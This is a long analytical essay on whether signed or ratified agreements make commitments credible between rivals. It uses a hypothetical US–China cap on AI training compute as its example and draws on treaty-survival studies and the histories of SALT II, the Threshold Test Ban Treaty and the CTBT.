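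The last problem is working out which issue lies behind a government's behaviour. If China held its training runs under the cap, its motive might be concern about dangerous AI, a shortage of electricity or a wish for better trade terms. Only the first would help Washington much in predicting how China would behave once it had the electricity and the trade deal. In a territorial dispute, by contrast, states usually want to make clear which issues they care about most, because they hope to win concessions on them. Yoder concludes that reassurance faces obstacles that threats do not, but does not conclude that it is impossible.

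### When the prize is powerful AI

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider an extreme case in which the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most or all mental work well before any rival does. This might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every field of power and keep that position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible. But a rival that feared one might attack first, so they ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use its AI to threaten other countries' survival.

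They identify two main difficulties. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that the gain from breaking the promise may outgrow any penalty. A fine that looks enormous today might be trivial once powerful AI had transformed the country's economy. Voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained by it, and other governments might no longer be able to punish the country.

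In their formal model, State A may be restrained or aggressive, and it backs its promise with a penalty, m, for breaking it. State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B holds off, A obtains the advantage and decides whether to use it. An aggressive A gains V from using it, minus the penalty, so it keeps its promise only if m is at least V. Suppose that domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 20. If B believed the promise, an aggressive A would avoid the war, break its promise and gain 80 after the penalty. With a penalty of 120, it would keep its promise.

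An aggressive A wants to avoid the war as much as a restrained A does, so it makes the promise whatever the size of the penalty, and B cannot tell from the promise which type it faces. If the penalty is 120, B is still safe, because even an aggressive A will hold back. Sunk costs do not protect B in this way, because an aggressive government has more to gain from a rival's patience than a restrained one does. It will accept any sunk cost that a restrained government would accept, and then break the promise.

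Patell and Guest think reducible costs are more promising. For example, the United States could keep a large stock of AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But the chips might be worth too little to deter a breach, and a sufficiently powerful United States might take them back by force.

The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's intentions may change. New people take office, and the same people may want different things once they have overwhelming power. In the earlier example, China puts the chance of American sincerity at 80% after ratification. If it also thinks there is a 25% chance that an insincere government will replace a sincere one while the cap is in force, its confidence in American compliance falls to 60%, below the 75% it needs to hold back. This worry is reasonable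 because a president can leave a treaty without the Senate's consent.

Patell and Guest reply that partial reassurance can be enough. A real adversary would be unsure whether a decisive advantage was possible, whether the United States would get one and whether it would use it. Suppose that China considers being overpowered five times as bad as a preventive war. China should attack only if it puts the risk of being overpowered above 20%. If it sees a 50% chance that the advantage is possible, an 80% chance that the United States would get it and a 60% chance that the United States would use it against China, the risk is 24%. Restraint measures that lowered the 60% to 40% would cut the risk to 16%, and China would have no reason to attack, even though it still deeply distrusted the United States. The measures might not need to be permanent either, if China expected to catch up.

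The argument is persuasive about preventing war, but the compute cap requires more trust. China will leave its rival alone if it believes that attacking would be worse than waiting, but it will keep its own developers under the cap only if it is confident enough in American compliance to give up training runs it could otherwise carry out. An American promise could easily be enough to prevent an attack but not enough to persuade China to observe the cap.

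## What the data say about signed, ratified and executive agreements

American agreements that went through the Senate have stayed in force longer than those that did not. This fits the idea that ratification shows commitment because it is politically difficult, but an agreement can stay in force for years while one side breaks it. There is less evidence on signatures. Some governments seem to change their conduct between signing and ratifying, but the studies that found this looked at human rights and trade, not arms control between rivals.

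### How long treaties and executive agreements last

Scholars disagree about which kind of American agreement a partner should prefer. Oona Hathaway argues that treaties are less reliable, because Congress may never pass the laws needed to carry them out and a president can withdraw from them unilaterally. Lisa Martin argued the opposite in 2005. Like Setear, she reasoned that the presidents who make the effort to win over the Senate are mostly those who intend to comply.

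Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* tested these claims on 7,966 agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. The State Department publishes an annual list of the agreements it considers in force, and Nyarko recorded when each one stopped appearing on it. Only 5% of the agreements were treaties in the constitutional sense, and the rest were executive agreements. About 20% of all the agreements had ended by the end of the data.

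Nyarko used survival analysis, a method from medical research that compares how long patients live under different treatments. It can include agreements that are still in force, although nobody knows yet how long they will last. In his main model, the risk that an agreement ends in a given year is

risk = baseline risk × e^(βT + controls)

where T is 1 for a treaty and 0 for an executive agreement. If β is below zero, treaties last longer. The controls cover the president who signed, the subject, the partner country and the president's support in the Senate, so that the model does not, for instance, mistake the stability of extradition agreements, 94% of which are treaties, for an effect of the treaty form.

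β was clearly negative in every version of the model. Nyarko's headline estimate is that a typical agreement signed in 1982 had a 15% chance of breaking down by 2012 if it was a treaty and a 50% chance if it was an executive agreement. The 50% is probably too high, because both figures appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the risk over the years. A cumulative hazard of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. Nyarko also gives 14% and 40%, taken from the survival curves. These are the better numbers to use, and the gap between them is still large.

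Nyarko prefers Martin's explanation. If it is right, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be widest when the president has little support in the Senate, because a treaty is then hardest to conclude. Nyarko split the data by Senate support and found β of −1.315 when support was low and −1.171 when it was high. A treaty's yearly risk of ending was therefore about 27% of a comparable executive agreement's when support was low and 31% when it was high. The difference is very small, and he calls the evidence preliminary. For most of the agreements, the president's party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats, so a treaty needed votes from the other party and was hard to conclude even when support was high.

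Treaties may be more credible than executive agreements even if they are no harder to make. Nyarko compares them to the "pinky swear", which is as easy to make as an ordinary promise but which children take more seriously because they have usually kept it. If presidents have used treaties for their most durable promises, other governments will expect them to keep doing so, and presidents have a reason not to disappoint them.

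### Lasting is not the same as complying

Nyarko measured duration because compliance is hard to define and harder to compare. There is no common scale for breaches of a tax treaty and breaches of a nuclear one. But a rival cares mostly about compliance. Judged by duration, a compute cap would count as durable even if the United States trained models above it for ten years without China noticing. A three-year cap that both sides kept and then let lapse would count as a failure.

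Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, points out that the State Department's list does not record why an agreement ended. Either the United States or its partner may have withdrawn, or the two may have replaced the agreement with a better one. Agreements that everyone ignores can also stay on the list indefinitely.

*Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019) makes the most damaging criticism, arguing that Nyarko left out the most important control, which is how long the parties meant the agreement to last. Between 1957 and 1967 the United States and Taiwan made four executive agreements on the sale of surplus American crops, each covering different goods and quantities. The cooperation lasted, although each agreement was temporary. Another example is START I, the US–Soviet treaty on cutting nuclear arsenals, which expired in December 2009 and appears in Nyarko's data as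 an agreement that ended.

Koremenos examined 76 agreements involving the United States from a random sample of the UN's treaty collection. The executive agreements were far more likely than the treaties to have an end date and to deal with matters such as commodity prices, where the parties could not predict how the benefits would change. She also notes that some treaties last because they require little. A vague human rights convention can run indefinitely without requiring the United States to do anything new, whereas the fixed-term coffee agreement of 1962 obliged it to help enforce export quotas despite its free-market principles.

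According to Swaine, Nyarko answers that governments may choose a short term because they do not trust each other, in which case an end date would itself be a sign of unreliability. That is surely true of some agreements, but it doesn't fit the crop sales. Until someone repeats the analysis with intended duration included, it is hard to know how much of the gap between 14% and 40% would remain.

There is also some doubt about who chooses the treaty form. Martin's explanation works best if the president picks that form to reassure the other country, but Swaine finds few cases of a foreign government insisting on a Senate vote. When the United States and Russia agreed to reduce their nuclear forces in 2002, Moscow wanted a binding agreement, but the push for a treaty came from American senators. A Chinese official should therefore hesitate before reading a president's decision to go to the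 Senate as a message to Beijing.

Nyarko's data do not cover promises that were never binding, such as a joint presidential statement on the compute cap. This gap is growing. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway write in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (2022) that such agreements increasingly overshadow both treaties and executive agreements.

### Who signs, and who goes on to ratify

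After the attacks of September 2001, the number of states that had signed the UN convention against the financing of terrorism rose from 42 to 131 in three months. Many then took a long time to ratify it. Elsig and Milewicz use this case in *The Politics of Treaty Signature* to introduce a wider pattern, in which the diplomats who negotiate a treaty influence whether their country signs it but have little to do with whether it ratifies.

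One study of 52 treaties, all open to every state and concluded between 1990 and 2005, used the size of each state's delegation to measure how heavily it took part in the negotiations. States that took part more heavily were more likely to sign, but not reliably more likely to ratify. The study's explanation is that diplomats become attached to a text they helped write and feel bound by the concessions they traded, so they press their governments to sign. A Brazilian negotiator of the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, recalled being pleased that one article repeated his delegation's instructions almost word for word. Parliaments and interest groups at home don't have this attachment.

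Delegation size is an imperfect measure, because a government that already wants a treaty will probably send more people to negotiate it. Still, the two steps differed strikingly, with established Western democracies leading the ranking for signatures and newly democratic states in Eastern Europe leading the one for ratifications. This gives a rival reason to discount a signature somewhat, since it partly reflects the views of people who will not decide on ratification.

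Signatures can still influence the people who decide whether to ratify. In *Signaling by signature*, Hugh-Jones, Milewicz and Ward (2018) modelled a veto player, such as a legislature, that is unsure whether a problem is important enough to justify a treaty. If several well-informed governments sign, the veto player can infer that it probably is. They tested the model on 126 environmental agreements and found that ratification was more likely when the signatories included countries with a lot of knowledge, in general or about the issue.

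Invented numbers show how this could work for the compute cap. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40% chance that very large training runs are dangerous. Suppose also that a well-informed government would sign a cap 90% of the time if they are and 50% of the time if they are not. One such signature would raise the senator's estimate to about 55%. Three would raise it to about 80%, if the governments reached their views independently.

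The senator would learn less from the Chinese signature, because Beijing might sign just to slow American developers down. Signatures from countries with good AI researchers but no chance of winning the race would be more informative, but a treaty between two states would not include them. Hugh-Jones and colleagues also measured ratification, not what governments did afterwards.

### Conduct between signature and ratification

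Signing a human rights treaty seems to go with better conduct in some states but not in others. Comstock (2021), in *Signature*, tested whether human rights improved after states signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights or the UN convention on women's rights. They improved in states whose legislatures stand in the way of ratification, but not in states without this barrier.

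She reasons that a government facing a difficult legislature takes signature seriously because signing is the step it can take. If a government could easily ratify but has only signed, there is less reason to think it means to comply. This agrees with the earlier point that a missing ratification is weak evidence against a president who faces a hostile Senate, and it puts the United States among the countries whose signatures are stronger evidence that they mean to comply.

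The finding is fragile, though. For the covenant, conduct in the states with legislative barriers improved after signature but got worse after ratification, while the reverse happened in the other states. It is hard to see why ratification should undo what signature achieved. One supporting case is also doubtful, because it links US civil rights gains in the late 1960s to the signing of a UN convention against racial discrimination, when the civil rights movement had been campaigning for years.

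A signature might improve conduct by giving campaigners something to quote. China signed the covenant in 1998 and had still not ratified it in 2022. In 2013 Amnesty International opposed giving China a place on the UN Human Rights Council, partly because China had not respected the covenant. It is not clear that China changed anything in response.

Trade agreements give governments a different reason to act early. In *Before ratification*, Baccini and Urpelainen (2013) found that developing countries adopted car emission standards after signing trade agreements with richer countries but before ratifying them. They argue that a government eager for a treaty's benefits will change its policies to please the people in the partner country whose support is needed for ratification.

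A researcher who compared a country's car standards just before and just after ratification would therefore see no change and might conclude that the treaty had achieved nothing, even though the prospect of the treaty had produced the standards. The finding also suggests that China could admit American inspectors to a few data centres in the months before the Senate votes on the compute cap, partly to win over doubtful senators. But a country that changes its policy to get a treaty ratified may lose interest in that policy once it has the treaty, and a finding about timing can't rule this out.

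### States that would have complied anyway

All these studies have trouble separating the effect of a commitment from the reasons for making it. Suppose 60 of 100 states would follow a treaty's rules with or without it, 40 would not follow them either way, and those 60 are more likely to join. Members would then comply more often than non-members, even though the treaty changed nobody's behaviour.

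| | Ratify | Do not ratify |
|---|---|---|
| Would follow the rules anyway | 50 | 10 |
| Would not follow them | 10 | 30 |

Of the 60 states that ratify, 83% follow the rules, compared with 25% of the 40 that do not ratify. A researcher who compared the two groups would see a gap of 58 points, even though the treaty had no effect.

The best-known dispute over this problem concerns Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement, under which governments promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international trade. In 2000 Beth Simmons found that governments which had accepted the article tended to comply with it. Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that these governments differed from the rest in ways Simmons had not measured. When von Stein used a statistical model designed to account for such differences, accepting the article seemed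 to have little effect of its own. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins answered in the same year that a treaty can both screen states and constrain them. They compared governments that had accepted the article with similar ones that had not, and still found an effect on compliance.

Neither method settles the question. Matching similar governments removes only the differences that a researcher can observe, while von Stein's model depends on assumptions about unobservable ones. In *Treaty Compliance and Violation*, a review of the field, Simmons (2010) concedes that the available remedies involve trade-offs and are "highly imperfect". States also choose treaty terms to suit purposes they already have, which adds to the difficulty.

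The dispute matters less to a rival than to a scholar, at least at first. China wants to know whether the United States will keep the compute cap. In the table, ratification causes no compliance but is still useful evidence of it, because learning that a state has ratified raises the estimated chance that it complies from 60% to 83%. Simmons draws a similar distinction, writing that signalling models predict compliance but do not explain it.

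The difference between screening and constraining matters if American intentions change after ratification, which Patell and Guest describe as the type shift problem. A treaty that only screens gives China evidence of what the American government wanted when it ratified. After such a change, China would depend on the treaty's power to constrain a government that no longer likes it, and von Stein found that power to be small.

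Screening also fails if insincere governments join in large numbers. Simmons elsewhere sorts governments into sincere ratifiers, which value a treaty and expect to comply; "false negatives", which support its aims but fail to ratify because of obstacles at home; and strategic ratifiers, which ratify to escape criticism or gain approval. She treats the United States as a regular false negative on human rights. If 30 of the 40 unwilling states in the table ratified strategically, instead of 10, only 62.5% of the ratifiers would follow the rules, and a rival would learn almost nothing from ratification.

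Ratifying a treaty for show is easiest where nobody checks compliance and approval is easy to win. An American president would struggle to deceive China this way because the Senate's rules make approval hard to win. China's government controls its legislature, so Chinese ratification of the cap would give Washington less protection against such deceit than American ratification would give Beijing.

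### From human rights and trade to arms control

Human rights treaties are in one respect a harder test of compliance than the compute cap, because no state will retaliate against a government that tortures prisoners by torturing its own. Under the cap, China could answer an American breach by training larger models itself, and fear of that response gives the United States a reason to comply. Simmons notes that this kind of reciprocity helps explain why trade agreements are stable and why armies observe some of the laws of war. The cap sets a precise ceiling of 10^28 operations, and she cites James Morrow's argument that precise rules support reciprocity by making it clearer when an enemy has broken them.

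But reciprocity requires each side to see what the other is doing. A tariff is public, and campaigners can often document an arrest, whereas a government might hide a training run from both its rival and its own citizens. Simmons reports doubts about whether reputation can sustain agreements where behaviour is hard to observe, so it would be unwise to expect a compute cap without inspections to match the compliance rates of trade agreements. The stakes are also higher than in most trade disputes, where a country that loses some exports to a cheating partner can usually recover.

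The mechanism behind Comstock's result probably applies poorly to AI agreements between rivals, because it relies on groups at home that want the treaty kept and can see when their government breaks it. Some American researchers and voters might demand compliance, but in a race with China others would call for breaking the treaty, and Chinese groups would have far less freedom to protest. Baccini and Urpelainen's argument should apply better, because it needs only a government that wants ratification and knows whose votes it still needs.

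Nyarko's figures come closest to the subject because they include defence agreements, but only 1% of those were treaties. He calculated the survival curves for a typical agreement, which was a defence agreement with Mexico under President Reagan, and Mexico was not a military rival. Arms treaties between rival great powers are too few for this kind of statistical analysis, so most of what is known about them comes from studying what each side did under individual treaties.

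## Arms limits kept without ratification: SALT II and the nuclear test ban

For seven years the United States and the Soviet Union kept to most of the limits in SALT II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that neither of them ratified. No state that signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 has openly tested a nuclear weapon since, although it has never entered into force. Rivals can evidently keep to arms limits for a long time without ratification. But they mostly gave up weapons and tests they no longer needed much, and each could see much of what the other was doing. Their signatures may therefore have caused only a small part of the restraint.

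### SALT II after the Senate stopped work on it

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, and Carter sent it to the Senate four days later. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, he asked the Senate on 3 January 1980 to delay its debate, and it never voted on the treaty. Carter then announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to a history of the treaty by the Federation of American Scientists. Ronald Reagan disliked the treaty but made much the same conditional promise in May 1982.

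In a January 1984 report to Congress, the Reagan administration held that the interim obligation had bound both countries only until 1981, when the United States made clear that it would not ratify SALT II, and that they had a political commitment from then on (Reagan Library, 1984). The United States kept observing the limits for five years after 1981, so the interim obligation can't explain its restraint in that period.

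SALT II mostly counted launchers, such as missile silos and submarine tubes, because they are easier to see than warheads. The 1979 figures in the table come from Reagan's statement of 27 May 1986 (Reagan Library, 1986).

| What the ceiling covered | Limit | How close the two sides came |
|---|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981 | The Soviet Union exceeded 2,400, by the American count |
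| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | The United States went over in November 1986 |
| Launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 1,200 | About 1,050 American and 750 Soviet in 1979; the Soviet Union was within a few of the limit by 1986 |
| Land-based launchers of multiple-warhead missiles | 820 | 550 American and about 600 Soviet in 1979; the Soviet Union was within a few of the limit by 1986 |

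The Soviet Union started well below the two ceilings at the bottom of the table and expanded its forces until it almost reached them. The overall ceiling would have required it to reduce its forces, and it never got down to that level.

### What each side scrapped

The Soviet Union dismantled more than 1,000 missiles and 14 Yankee-class submarines between the early 1970s and 1986 to stay within SALT I and SALT II, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* (1986). The Soviet navy had commissioned the first Yankee in 1967, so all 14 submarines were less than twenty years old when they were dismantled. The United States destroyed eight Polaris submarines and was retiring its Titan missiles. In 1985 it also dismantled a Poseidon submarine, the *Sam Rayburn*, when a seventh Trident submarine went to sea.

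The eighth Trident was due to start sea trials in May 1986. Its 24 launchers would take the United States over the limit of 1,200 unless the navy retired two more Poseidons with 16 launchers each. In a secret *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)* (1986), Reagan's national security adviser, John Poindexter, noted that the two submarines were old, with nearly exhausted reactor cores, and thought the military would most likely retire them anyway. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had told Reagan that the limits had only a marginal effect on either side's overall military capability.

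The United States had therefore given up little to comply. It would have to give up more in November 1986, when fitting a 131st B-52 bomber to carry cruise missiles would put the air force over the next limit. No submarine would be due for retirement then, so the United States would have to delay the bombers or scrap missiles it still wanted.

### How each side checked the other

Neither country had inspectors on the other's territory. They relied on what the treaty called national technical means, such as photographic satellites and equipment that picked up telemetry, the radio signals missiles send back during test flights. Both agreed not to interfere with these methods or to conceal weapons in ways that impeded them.

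The negotiators also wrote rules to make counting easier. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show how many warheads the missile inside carries. Once either side had tested a type of missile with several warheads, the treaty therefore counted every missile of that type as having them. The treaty also banned the Soviet SS-16 missile, partly because it shared components with the shorter-range SS-20 and American analysts would have struggled to tell the two apart. The Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body, dealt with complaints.

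The complaints that the commission failed to settle were mostly about provisions that were hard to check or loosely worded. The treaty let each side encrypt its telemetry except where this impeded verification, and the two governments disagreed about when it did. It also allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, defined partly as one that differed from an existing missile by more than 5% in length, diameter or weight. The Soviet Union said that the SS-24 was its new type and the SS-25 a permitted modification of an older missile. In 1984 the Reagan administration called the SS-25 a "probable" violation on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence, and by June 1985 Reagan was calling it a clear and irreversible violation.

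The administration knew that the Soviet Union was observing most of the numerical limits. Poindexter told Reagan that the Soviets were still dismantling multiple-warhead systems to make room for new ones, as the SALT procedures required, and were exceeding only the overall ceiling. Reagan did not mention the dismantling in his public statement that May.

### Why the United States stopped observing it

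Reagan announced on 27 May 1986 that the United States would base its forces on the Soviet threat and not on the SALT limits. He cited the SS-25, encrypted telemetry, the continuing Soviet build-up and the lack of progress in arms talks. He added that the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. He still retired two Poseidon submarines, citing cost, which kept the country within the limits for six more months.

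Among his advisers, Secretary of State George Shultz opposed breaking the limits, while Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger wanted to break them at once by keeping the submarines. Poindexter recommended waiting until November, when the economic and military case for exceeding the limits would be stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* (1986) reported that a B-52 landed at a base in Texas on 28 November, taking the United States past the limit of 1,320. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, called it "a major mistake".

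The United States gave Soviet violations as its official reason for exceeding the limit, and some of its complaints were probably justified. But it had been making most of them since at least January 1984 while still complying. It exceeded the limit when compliance would first have required it to give up weapons it wanted to keep.

It is harder to say whether SALT II kept the Soviet arsenal smaller. Its supporters argued in 1986 that without the treaty the Soviet Union could add more than 6,000 warheads by putting more on its largest missile, the SS-18. The administration replied, in a report to Congress published by the American Presidency Project, that the Soviet Union would not necessarily expand its arsenal much beyond the increases it already planned, since it had more than enough weapons. Both sides had a policy to defend. The scrapping of the Yankee submarines is evidence for the supporters'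 view, because a navy would not normally discard so many vessels of that age.

### A dispute about the size of Soviet tests

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified it for sixteen years, but according to FAS, each announced separately in 1976 that it would respect the limit in the meantime.

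American officials suspected the Soviet Union of testing above the limit. The Reagan administration conceded in a 1984 report that the evidence was ambiguous but found that a number of tests were a "likely" violation. Outside critics were more confident. The Heritage Foundation complained in *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) that the Carter administration had made a technical correction in 1977 that lowered its estimates of Soviet yields, so that tests once put at about 300 kilotons were judged compliant.

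The correction was sound. Seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the magnitude of the waves it sends through the ground, and American scientists had worked out the relationship at their own test site in Nevada. The rock beneath Nevada absorbs more of this energy than the rock beneath the Soviet site in Kazakhstan, so an identical bomb produced a larger signal there. A common formula is

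magnitude = a + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield)

where *a* depends on the site. Doubling the yield adds only 0.75 × 0.30, or about 0.23, to the magnitude. If analysts set *a* too low by that amount, a Soviet test of exactly 150 kilotons would look like one of 300.

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that Soviet tests were consistent with the treaty's limit (quoted in a document hosted by FAS). That August and September, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site (Reagan Library, 1988). The two presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the Senate then approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*. It entered into force that December.

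Both governments allowed these visits before either had ratified. For years before that, the United States had accused the Soviet Union of violations when it was probably complying, because American measurements of Soviet tests were not accurate enough. Signing the treaty had not improved those measurements.

### The CTBT and the 44 states that can block it

The CTBT bans nuclear explosions of any size. The states negotiating it in Geneva needed consensus and failed to reach it in August 1996, so the treaty's supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) calls this an unusual ending. President Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September, the day it opened for signature.

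The nuclear test ban treaty sets an unusually demanding condition for taking effect. All 44 states on a named list, which took part in the negotiations and had nuclear reactors at the time, must ratify it, so any one of them can keep it from taking effect for every country. Even if each state had a 95% chance of ratifying, and they decided independently, the chance that all 44 would ratify would be 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10%.

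By September 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2026). Nine of the 44 states that must ratify before the treaty takes effect have still not done so. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, in *Nuclear Testing* (2026), list China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States as having signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea as having done neither.

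The US Senate voted on the test ban treaty on 13 October 1999. Fifty-one senators voted against it, and 34 would have been enough to block it. Opponents argued that it would hold back the American arsenal while rivals cheated undetected. President Obama promised in 2009 to pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively" but spent his effort on New START instead. Neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration asked the Senate to vote again.

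Russia had ratified the treaty but revoked its ratification in November 2023. Its officials said this matched the position of the United States, and that Russia would not test unless the Americans did. Russia remains a signatory, so the change may have made very little legal difference. The interim obligation of a state that has ratified ends if entry into force is "unduly delayed", as Russia could have argued after more than two decades, but a signatory's obligation has no such time limit.

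### The 2016 dispute over Article 18

Whether a signatory may test before the CTBT takes effect depends on how one reads the interim obligation. On a narrow reading, a state could explode a nuclear bomb one year, ratify the treaty the next, and still comply fully from then on. The Obama administration tried to close this gap in September 2016, when China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly declared that any nuclear explosion "would defeat the object and purpose of the CTBT".

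Eight days later the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2310* (2016) noted the statement and called on all states to refrain from testing. It also acknowledged that national moratoria, which are voluntary halts to testing, lack the permanent and legally binding effect that the treaty would have. Fourteen members voted for it and Egypt abstained, as Taheran reported in *UN Security Council Backs CTBT* (2016).

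Many Republican senators saw this as a way around their 1999 vote. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Administration's Proposal for a U.N. Resolution* (2017), the record of a hearing held before the resolution passed, includes letters from both sides. Bob Corker, the committee's chairman, wrote to Obama that the joint statement could limit later presidents through customary law. Secretary of State John Kerry replied that the resolution would be non-binding. He wrote that signatories did have a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but that a future administration could end that duty by making clear that the United States no longer intended to become a party.

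Stephen Rademaker, a former State Department official, told the committee that this made little sense. After the 1999 vote, the Clinton administration had assured other governments that the United States was still bound as a signatory. The Bush administration announced that the country would not become a party, and in 2008 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice wrote that it had no obligations as a signatory. Obama's officials were now saying that it did. Rademaker asked whether the duty was "like a light switch" that each president could flip, whatever the Senate had decided.

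Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center think tank, answered that the alternative was a "radical new legal theory" under which a state could violate a treaty it had just signed. The Reagan administration had not held that theory. It accused the Soviet Union of breaching legal obligations under two treaties that neither country had ratified. One of its complaints was about encrypting telemetry, which a state can easily stop doing once it ratifies.

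Thirty-three Republican senators threatened to cut off money for the CTBT's monitoring organisation, which got nearly a quarter of its funding from the United States. After the resolution passed, Corker and two other leading critics accepted that it created no new legal prohibition. The joint statement strengthened the signatures somewhat, since none of the five governments can now easily argue that a single test leaves the treaty's purpose intact. But Kerry's letter also showed Moscow and Beijing that the next president could end the American duty with an announcement.

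### The testing order and the charge against China

On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis" with other countries. He did not make clear whether he meant nuclear explosions. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. Within days the energy secretary said the American tests would not be explosive, and by late September 2026 none had been. President Putin ordered his officials to prepare options for testing, and his spokesman said Russia would follow if the United States tested first.

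That autumn the United States voted for the first time against the UN's annual resolution in support of the CTBT. The count was 168 to 1, with India, Mauritius and Syria abstaining (Rusten, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, 2026). The American delegation said the country was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification", which does not clearly rule out ratifying later. The Bush administration went further in 2003, when it said that the United States "will not become a Party". By that standard, the duty probably survived the vote.

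The most serious accusation came on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told diplomats in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared others with planned yields in the hundreds of tonnes. He said China had hidden its tests by decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less energy reaches the surrounding rock. Another American official said that on the day of the alleged test, a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at Lop Nur, China's test site, and that the seismic signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake. China called the allegations "outright lies".

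### Why the monitoring network could not settle it

The treaty's International Monitoring System has more than 300 stations and has detected all six North Korean tests. It runs provisionally under a commission that the signatories set up in November 1996. On 22 June 2020 it recorded two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart. According to Rusten, the commission's head, Robert Floyd, said they were more than 100 kilometres from the northern edge of the Chinese site. That fits poorly with the American claim about the location.

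Floyd said that the network can identify nuclear explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, and that both events were far below that level. The data alone could not show what had caused them. Decoupling makes identification harder, because a 300-tonne explosion in a cavity that reduced the signal to a tenth would look like one of 30 tonnes. Data from other civilian seismic networks were also inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026).

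Under the treaty, a doubtful signal can be checked by sending inspectors, who could look for radioactive gas or a collapsed cavity. But inspections and the treaty's formal procedures for demanding an explanation become available only after it enters into force. China and the United States, which made the accusation, are both among the nine states whose missing ratifications prevent that, so both have helped keep inspectors out of Lop Nur. American ratification alone would not have changed this, because eight others would still be missing.

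The United States made its charge public more than five years after the event, by which time physical evidence of so small an explosion would be much harder to find. Rusten and the Arms Control Association both want the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites without waiting for the treaty to enter into force. Rusten suggests instruments that count neutrons to reveal whether an experiment produced a chain reaction. Such measures would resemble the exchange of visits in 1988, though relations between the governments are much worse now.

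### Did the signatures stop the tests?

The five powers that made the 2016 statement all signed the CTBT, and none has openly tested since. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea six times between 2006 and 2017, and none of the three had signed. This record suggests that signing restrained states, but it has the same screening problem as before. Governments that expected to test had good reason not to sign, so the treaty may have sorted states by what they already intended. India and Pakistan have also refrained from testing since 1998 without signing the treaty.

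The dates also weaken the case that signing caused the restraint. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, years before there was a treaty to sign. France and China are better evidence for it. Both were still testing in 1996 and stopped in the months before they signed, so the approaching treaty may well have led them to stop, though it may equally have led them to rush through the tests they wanted first.

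American behaviour offers a rough test of how much a signatory's legal duty restrains it on its own. The United States considered itself bound under Clinton, not bound under George W. Bush and bound again under Obama, and it carried out no explosive test under any of them. If the duty had been a major reason for this restraint, one would expect at least some preparation for testing when it lapsed. The Bush administration wanted to keep the option open, and in 2007 it warned against constraining a successor that might need to test, but it kept the moratorium.

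A lack of need to test explains this restraint well. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-odd nuclear explosions, and it now maintains its weapons with computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. Its energy and defence secretaries have certified every year since 1996 that they see no technical or military reason to test. Russia also has a long record of tests to draw on. Rusten points out that the two countries would lose much of this advantage if everyone started testing again.

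China has tested far less than the others and would gain more from new data as it expands its arsenal, so lack of need explains its restraint less well than theirs. If the American charge is false, China has held back for thirty years despite having a reason to test, which would be fairly good evidence that the treaty or the norm around it restrained China. If the charge is true, the signature failed to prevent testing in the case where it mattered most, though it may still have had some effect. DiNanno said that China concealed its tests because it knew they violated its commitments, and a government that has to muffle its explosions learns less from them than it would from open tests.

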